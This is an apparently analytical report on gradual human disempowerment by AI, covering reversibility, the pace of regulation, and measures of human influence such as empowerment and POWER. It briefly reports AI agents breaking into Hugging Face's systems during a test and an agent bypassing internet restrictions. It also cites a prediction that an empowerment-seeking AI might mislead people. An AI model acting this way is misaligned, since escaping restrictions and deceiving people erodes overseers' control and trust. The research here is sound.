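| Work | What might lock in | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of human influence | Conceptual argument |
| Finnveden and colleagues | An institution's goals | Argument about feasibility |
| Qiu and colleagues | Beliefs | Simulations and ChatGPT data |
| Hila | Unchecked use of AI | Game theory |
| Peterson | Automated administration | Formal model |
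| Sahoo | Loss of officials' skills | Simulation |

Only Qiu and colleagues and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) use data on real behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* studies how individual conversations with AI can leave people acting against their own values, and it treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem.

### Which changes can people undo?

"AI-driven change" covers things that a company can reverse in an afternoon and things that nobody can reverse at all.

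| Change | How to undo it | What makes that hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Its owner switches it off | Users who depend on it |
| Automated workflow | Staff take the work back | Retraining, lost records, backlogs |
| Lost skills | People practise again | Too few people left to teach them |
| Data centre | Its owner shuts it or finds another use | Money already spent |
| Published model weights | Nobody can | Copies on private computers |

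A hosted model runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can withdraw it at any time. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Customers' preferences took effect quickly in this case, though customers are not the same group as the public.

Automated workflows can take years to reverse. In 2016, Australia's government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that automatically calculated how much welfare recipients supposedly owed. It abandoned the scheme in 2020 after legal challenges and agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. The software was far simpler than modern AI, but the case shows that a government can undo automated administration, though at great expense and after several years of harm.

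Some evidence suggests that skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find bowel growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the doctors could regain the skill with practice.

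Data centres are irreversible investments in the economic sense, because their owners can close them but can't recover most of the cost. The owners therefore have a strong reason to oppose any policy that would leave the buildings idle.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week copies were circulating publicly. Even if a majority later opposed the release, it could not recall those copies, so the model will remain available. But a society can still change how it uses AI, because governments can restrict how businesses use such a model, and its importance declines as better ones appear.

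A change can also move down the table over time as it becomes harder to reverse. A town that replaces one clerk with a hosted model can rehire the clerk a month later. But if every town uses models instead of clerks for twenty years, there may be no clerks left to hire.

### How fast are laws, and how fast is AI?

Comparisons of speed usually set slow laws against fast technology. For laws, these are the waits between a formal proposal and the date when its main duties apply:

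| Law | Proposed | Duties apply | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 years |
| Illinois, AI in employment | February 2023 | January 2026 | 2.9 years |
| New York, most advanced models | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 years |
| Illinois, AI in therapy | Early 2025 | August 2025 | About half a year |

The EU postponed part of its law after the law was already in force. The high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved them to the dates in the table, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The postponement took about eight months from the European Commission's proposal in November 2025, whereas the rules had taken years to write. The New York date is from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier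 AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

These waits begin when someone proposes a law, which may be years after people first wanted it, or before most of them had heard of the subject. They therefore don't measure how long a law takes to follow public opinion. The Commission proposed its law nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The four laws also differ in scope. Illinois could act on therapy within months because it was banning one narrow practice.

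The usual measure of AI's pace is the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length that models manage 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a doubling "roughly every four months". METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours.

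Businesses have changed much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, August 2026) cite answers to the same Census Bureau question, which together show the share of US firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The number of firms using AI rose by about a fifth in that time, while a four-month doubling time would quadruple task length. At that pace, the share of firms using AI would take more than two years to double. A firm that only drafts emails with AI also counts as a user, so the share that has handed over important decisions is presumably smaller.

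### Why a doubling time is not a hazard

A doubling time describes only how quickly a capability grows. For an outcome to lock in, someone also has to adopt the technology, rely on it for decisions that matter, and lose the ability to go back. Capability can double many times without any of this happening. The risk of lock-in can also rise suddenly when capability isn't growing, for example if a government signs a contract that it can't cancel.

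Suppose the hazard for some outcome is 1 percent a year. If it rose in proportion to task length, it would be 8 percent after one year and 64 percent after two. If it rose in proportion to the share of firms using AI, it would be 1.4 percent and then 1.8 percent. Nobody knows whether the hazard follows either measure. It might fall if better AI made it cheaper to replace old systems.

Anyone concerned about speed needs an argument that connects it to irreversible decisions, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) offer one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Human thought and institutional schedules would not speed up to match, which they call asymmetric acceleration. People living through it would feel as if they were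 awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a slow institutional schedule, they cite the American drug regulator's meeting on a Covid vaccine, held almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

If technology speeds up more than government does, a smaller share of government's eventual response to public preferences survives. That share is *r*/(*r* + *λ*), where *r* is the yearly rate of response and *λ* is the yearly hazard of lock-in. At the rate of 0.067 from Caughey and Warshaw's 2018 article and a hazard of 1 percent, 87 percent of the response survives. If technology then moves ten times as fast, and each new development is as likely to lock something in as before, the hazard rises to 10 percent and the surviving share falls to 40 percent. Governments that responded twice as fast would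 raise the share to 57 percent, but they would have to respond ten times as fast to restore it to 87 percent.

This calculation assumes that lock-ins arrive in step with new technology. If they instead depend on how quickly organisations adopt it, the slow growth in firms' use of AI suggests a much smaller rise.

### What the training pauses show

Some decisions about AI are still reversible. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, it announced a broader pause after an agent got round a restriction on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses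 training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

The people in charge of a training run can stop it within days. But these pauses don't measure public influence, because the companies made them after incidents and decided for themselves when to resume. They might have done the same if the public had been indifferent. Fear of a public reaction may have contributed, but estimating how much would require cases in which opinion changed without an incident.

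### Could governments speed up?

Governments can act much faster than usual in a crisis. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany's parliament voted within four months to close every reactor in the country. The EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, less than a year after an outcry over such images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. If AI causes visible disasters, *r* could rise just when it matters. Jedlička expects even the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause political upheaval.

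But acting quickly in a crisis also has risks. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Many of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. A crisis can thus raise *λ* along with *r*. It can also lead to worse decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy's view that, with only a day to decide during the Cuban missile crisis, the American government would have chosen a much riskier course.

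A slow loss of influence may never cause a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control could go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. In Sahoo's model, crises make this problem worse because responding to them takes up staff who might have noticed the loss.

Another proposal is to give regulators their own AI. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes quickly. They want AI systems that represent people's values in enough detail to apply them to new situations, so that institutions can renegotiate rules sooner. They imagine AI agents that negotiate limits on infrastructure in real time on the public's behalf, but describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with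 few working examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend building AI tools for collective decisions now and removing rules that needlessly keep advanced AI out of government.

Such tools would shorten some delays more than others. In the coal state described earlier, cleaner air took sixteen years. If AI let legislators notice the change in opinion immediately and decide in one year instead of three, the wait would still be thirteen years. The gain would be larger for rules about software, where a decision can take effect almost at once.

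A regulator that relies on AI needs standardised rules to keep its decisions reviewable, but in Peterson's model a later government could learn to exploit those rules. Peterson doesn't recommend avoiding such systems, but the model supports limiting how many versions of a decision officials can test, separating those who evaluate decisions from those who carry them out, and providing quick ways to challenge the results. Some of these safeguards would use up part of the time that automation saves.

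### Has anyone estimated the hazard?

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have estimated *λ* for any AI-driven change. Sahoo's figure of 15 to 20 years is the closest, but it comes from a simulation. Davidson's factor of ten is a guess about which outcome is more likely and gives no annual rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a probability of permanently losing human agency but uses it only to illustrate the structure of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. In June 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* still called for a formal framework.

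Researchers could estimate the hazard for some narrow changes. Suppose they followed 200 public agencies for three years after each had automated the same kind of decision, giving 600 agency-years. If 12 agencies lost the ability to return to human decisions, the hazard would be about 2 percent a year. If none did, it would probably be below 0.5 percent. As with neglected laws, it would be hard to tell agencies that had lost this ability from those that had never tried to go back. Even a good estimate would apply only to the systems in use during those three years, and the hazard could be quite different for more capable AI.

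## What should an indicator of influence report?

Nobody can observe the full policy response to a 2026 shift in opinion until most of the time for protecting it has passed. If policy follows opinion as slowly as Caughey and Warshaw's 2018 article suggests, about half of the response will still be to come in 2036. Researchers can measure a thirty-year response today only for opinions that shifted in 1996 or earlier, under institutions that may have changed since. To give useful warning, an indicator therefore has to rely on something people can observe now, and its users need to know how far ahead it predicts.

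### What the proposed metrics cover

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics, though they concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. Here are some of their suggestions, with the horizon each one covers:

| Metric | What it tracks | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of GDP | How much of the economy runs on AI | Present |
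| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Delegation by companies | Present |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Who produces culture | Present |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the law | Present |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Whether outcomes respond to people | Not stated |

Only the last of these directly measures influence, and it needs a time horizon. With a horizon of one year, it would show almost no response even in the American states, where policy eventually follows opinion.

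The economic metrics have a long baseline. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so a large fall would stand out. Overall growth is a poor guide, because people could become richer while losing their say over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings of feedback between systems, such as AI taking part in lobbying. These signs might give more notice, but only if researchers can show that such changes come before a loss of political influence.

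The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with related news. These can show how quickly AI is taking on new roles, but subtracting AI's influence from the total doesn't give human influence. Suppose AI drafts every planning decision in one town, and when residents start to want more housing, the number of permits rises within two years. In another town, clerks write every decision by hand and ignore the residents. Only the first town's residents have any influence, even though AI drafts all of its decisions and none of the second town's.

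The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily have lost power in any important sense. It suggests interviewing people who use AI and checking whether they can predict what a system will do. Researchers could also send officials some AI decisions that they ought to reject, and count how many the officials approve. One reply points out that this would miss some institutional failures. An official may spot a bad decision but keep quiet for fear of liability, or the institution may be slow to correct it.

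*Who's in Charge?* describes teams of people and AI that beat human-only teams because they are more efficient, although their work expresses different values. Researchers could also look for this difference in values by giving both kinds of team the same task. This comparison would help to separate useful assistance from displacement, but it too covers only the present.

### Counting the outcomes people can still reach

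Another approach is to measure what people could still bring about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this in 2005, called empowerment. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain, it is the greatest amount of information that a sequence of *n* actions can convey to what someone later observes:

*n*-step empowerment = the maximum of MI(*A*; *S*)

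*A* is the sequence of actions and *S* is the state observed afterwards. MI is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions, so the measure describes what people could do, whether or not they do it.

For example, suppose voters choose between two laws, and the government enacts their choice 90 percent of the time and the other law 10 percent of the time. One vote then gives them 0.53 bits of empowerment. They would have 1 bit if the government always obeyed and none if it chose by tossing a coin.

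When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 100 cells. Five moves can reach between 11 and 46 cells, depending on the starting cell, so empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits.

A one-way door shows why *n* matters. Seven rooms in a row are numbered 1 to 7, and Ana is in room 4. At each step she can stay or move to a neighbouring room. If the door between rooms 2 and 3 opens only from room 2, she can no longer reach rooms 1 and 2.

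| Steps | Ordinary doors | One-way door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 rooms (1.58 bits) | 3 rooms (1.58 bits) |
| 2 | 5 rooms (2.32 bits) | 4 rooms (2.00 bits) |
| 3 | 7 rooms (2.81 bits) | 5 rooms (2.32 bits) |

One-step empowerment is the same in both cases, although Ana has permanently lost two rooms. Similarly, a society that hands a task to AI may have as many choices next year as before, because the options it lost would have taken several years to carry out. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect changes beyond *n* steps. Reporting empowerment for several values of *n* would help, but nobody can count a society's possible futures the way they can count rooms. The count also depends on how finely someone divides those futures, since two tax rates a cent apart could be one outcome or two.

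### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that *n* is an arbitrary choice, and that in some environments empowerment jumps back and forth between odd and even values of *n* for ever. Their alternative, which they call POWER, gives later outcomes gradually less weight instead of cutting them off. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well someone could do:

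POWER = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × the average over goals of (*V* − *R*)

Each goal assigns a reward to every state. *V* is the largest total reward someone could collect from the present state onward, with each step counting *γ* times as much as the one before. *R* is the reward for the present state, which it's too late to affect. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each step is a year, an outcome ten years away has 11 percent of its full weight when *γ* is 0.8 and 60 percent when *γ* is 0.95.

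Suppose each goal gives every room a random reward between 0 and 1. When *γ* is close to 0, only the next step matters, and Ana's POWER is 0.75 with either door, because the best of three random rewards averages 0.75. When *γ* is close to 1, her POWER is 0.875 with ordinary doors and 0.833 with the one-way door.

The loss is small because five rooms will usually include a good one. If every goal rewarded only room 1, Ana's long-run POWER would fall from 1 to 0. Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on which goals are chosen, and show that some choices give even a dead end the highest possible POWER. Anyone who publishes such a figure should therefore state which goals it covers. For a society, these would have to include goals that people don't have yet but might later adopt.

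### Options that people don't know how to use

Both measures can credit people with control that they can't use. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where you could choose the winning ticket but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. The forum post makes the same point about an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. If the remote has 1,024 buttons with different effects, one press gives them 10 bits of empowerment, but their chance of getting the effect they want is less than 0.1 percent.

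Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that takes people's knowledge and mistakes into account. They designed it as an objective for AI systems, but it also shows what an indicator of influence would have to specify. For each possible goal, they use a model of human behaviour to find *C*, the probability that a person will attain the goal, reduced for any delay. The person's power in bits is then

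*I* = log₂(the sum of *C*^*ζ* over all goals)

They suggest setting *ζ* to 2, which gives unreliable options little weight. If we ignore delay and count the present state as a goal already attained, the remote control gives its owner about 10 bits of power when she knows what every button does and about 0.001 bits when she knows nothing about the buttons.

Delay greatly affects this measure. Suppose voters can choose among four laws, one of which is already in force, and a goal loses 5 percent of its value for each year they have to wait. They have 1.89 bits of power if the other three would take one year to enact, 1.05 bits if ten years, and 0.19 bits if thirty. A second discount rate sets how much people's future power counts relative to their power today. At 5 percent a year, power in forty-five years has a tenth of the weight of power now. Heitzig and Potham treat both rates as value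 judgements, which data can't settle.

To combine people's power into one figure, they use

*P* = −log₂(the sum of 2^(−*ξI*) over all people)

where a higher *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power. Even with *ξ* = 1, two people with 1 bit each score slightly higher than one person with 10 bits and another with none. With *ξ* = 3, if everyone starts with 1 bit, taking one person's only bit can't be made up for by any gain to seven others. They treat inequality over time similarly, so plenty of power in some years only partly makes up for having little in others. A single responsiveness figure for "the public" has no such protection. As Gilens's results suggest, it could look healthy while policy followed mainly the affluent.

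Heitzig and Potham also work out when an AI system with this objective should ask people to confirm an order that it can't undo. If people make mistakes 10 percent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent, the system should ask once. Doing so raises the discounted chance that they get what they wanted from 89 to 96 percent, and asking twice brings no further gain.

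Their results come from theory and simple examples, and they leave estimating power in large, realistic settings to later work. The measure's accuracy also depends on how well it models human behaviour. They predict that an AI system with this objective might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped those people achieve their goals. A high score therefore wouldn't prove that people understood their situation.

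### Influence now and the means of restoring it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses separate quantities for people's current influence and the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A country under emergency rule may have little public influence this year but a good chance of getting it back at the next election, while a prosperous country may follow public opinion closely but dismiss everyone who could run its services without AI. The paper also warns that a long period without recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. If people still haven't regained their influence by 2040, an analyst should report only that, unless they can also explain why no realistic way to regain it remains. Meanwhile, researchers could measure how often people detect a loss of control while they can still respond effectively.

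### A proposal for several readings

The paper suggests that separate measures may be more informative than a single score, because benefits, oversight and the capacity to recover can move in different directions. The set of readings that follows is a new and untested proposal. It would show how outcomes have responded at several stated horizons, whether later shifts in opinion have less effect than earlier ones, what going back would cost, and whether going back works in practice. For an invented benefits agency that automates its decisions in 2026, the published figures might look like this:

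| Reading | 2026 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Response after 1 year | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Response after 4 years | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.14 ± 0.05 |
| Response after 10 years | 0.30 ± 0.12 | 0.29 ± 0.12 |
| Time to return to human decisions | 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost of returning | $2 million | $40 million |
| Successful trial reversals | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The first three rows give no reason for concern. The ten-year figure for 2031 comes from opinions that shifted in 2021, so half of the period it covers came before the automation. The last three rows show that the agency is losing its ability to go back.

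### Responses at several horizons

The American states have the best data for this reading, but even there a thirty-year figure would be mostly extrapolation and should be labelled that way. Each figure also needs a margin of error and the dates of the opinion shifts it is based on. No ten-year record can exist yet for anything that AI has changed only recently.

A government could improve its one-year figure by responding quickly on minor issues and ignoring major ones. An independent body could make this harder by choosing the issues in advance. A government could also persuade people to want what it already planned to do, which would make policy appear to follow opinion. Even without such manipulation, the figures would not reflect a constant risk of lock-in.

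### Earlier and later shifts

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that time-series or longitudinal studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. One such study could compare the effects of earlier and later shifts in opinion over the same length of time. Caughey and Warshaw's estimates for separate eras already allow this comparison for the American states.

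Detecting a decline could still take too long. Suppose the first-year effect of opinion falls by 10 percent a year, from 0.036 to 0.013 over a decade. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant by the usual test, even though people have lost almost two thirds of their immediate influence. Analysts should therefore publish the estimated decline and its uncertainty without waiting for the decline to become significant.

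Analysts could also hide a decline in influence, or make one appear, by choosing where one era ends and the next begins, so they should fix the dates before they see the results. If the mix of issues changes between eras, a difference between them may reflect the new mix instead of a change in influence.

### The cost and time of reversal

For each important system, an agency could estimate how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to return to human decisions or switch to a different supplier. If the change would take longer than an electoral term, a government elected to make it couldn't finish before the next election. The agency could more easily count the employees who can still do the work without AI.

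Evidence on how quickly that number might fall is weak. Sahoo assumes that institutions lose 8 percent of their capacity a year, which would halve it in a little over eight years. This assumption is based partly on outsourcing research that found knowledge losses of 5 to 15 percent. But Sahoo also cites a study that measured skill losses of 10 to 15 percent a month among people relying on AI, which would add up to more than 70 percent in a year. Individual skills may well fade faster than institutional knowledge, but the gap between these rates is too wide to treat 8 percent as a measurement.

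Estimates of reversal costs are also easy to distort. Officials who want to buy a system have a reason to understate them, and suppliers who want their contracts renewed have a reason to exaggerate them. Auditors could compare past estimates with what actual reversals cost. The estimates would still not show whether anyone with the authority to reverse a change would be willing to do so. The indicator should list some changes, such as the publication of a model's weights, as impossible to reverse.

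### Trial reversals

The best way to check such an estimate is to try working without AI again. An agency could pick offices at random and have them work without AI for two weeks, then compare their decisions, backlogs and errors with those of other offices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends learning from recovery exercises but reports no results from any. Grid operators already run a similar test when they check whether certain power plants can restart without outside electricity. The Polish study of colonoscopies is a partial example because it measured how well doctors worked without AI after they had begun using it.

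Useful results wouldn't need many trials. If sixty randomly chosen offices all managed without AI, the true failure rate would probably be below 5 percent. The public might wait longer or receive worse decisions during a trial, so agencies should begin with services where mistakes are easy to correct.

An agency that knew the trial dates in advance could keep retired experts on call or send its best staff to the chosen offices. Unannounced trials would make this harder. But even a fair trial would show only that staff can return to making decisions themselves, and the public might still have no way to make them do so. A trial could also overstate how well the whole agency would cope, because one office can get through two weeks by borrowing experienced staff from its neighbours, but not if every office has to return to human decisions at once.
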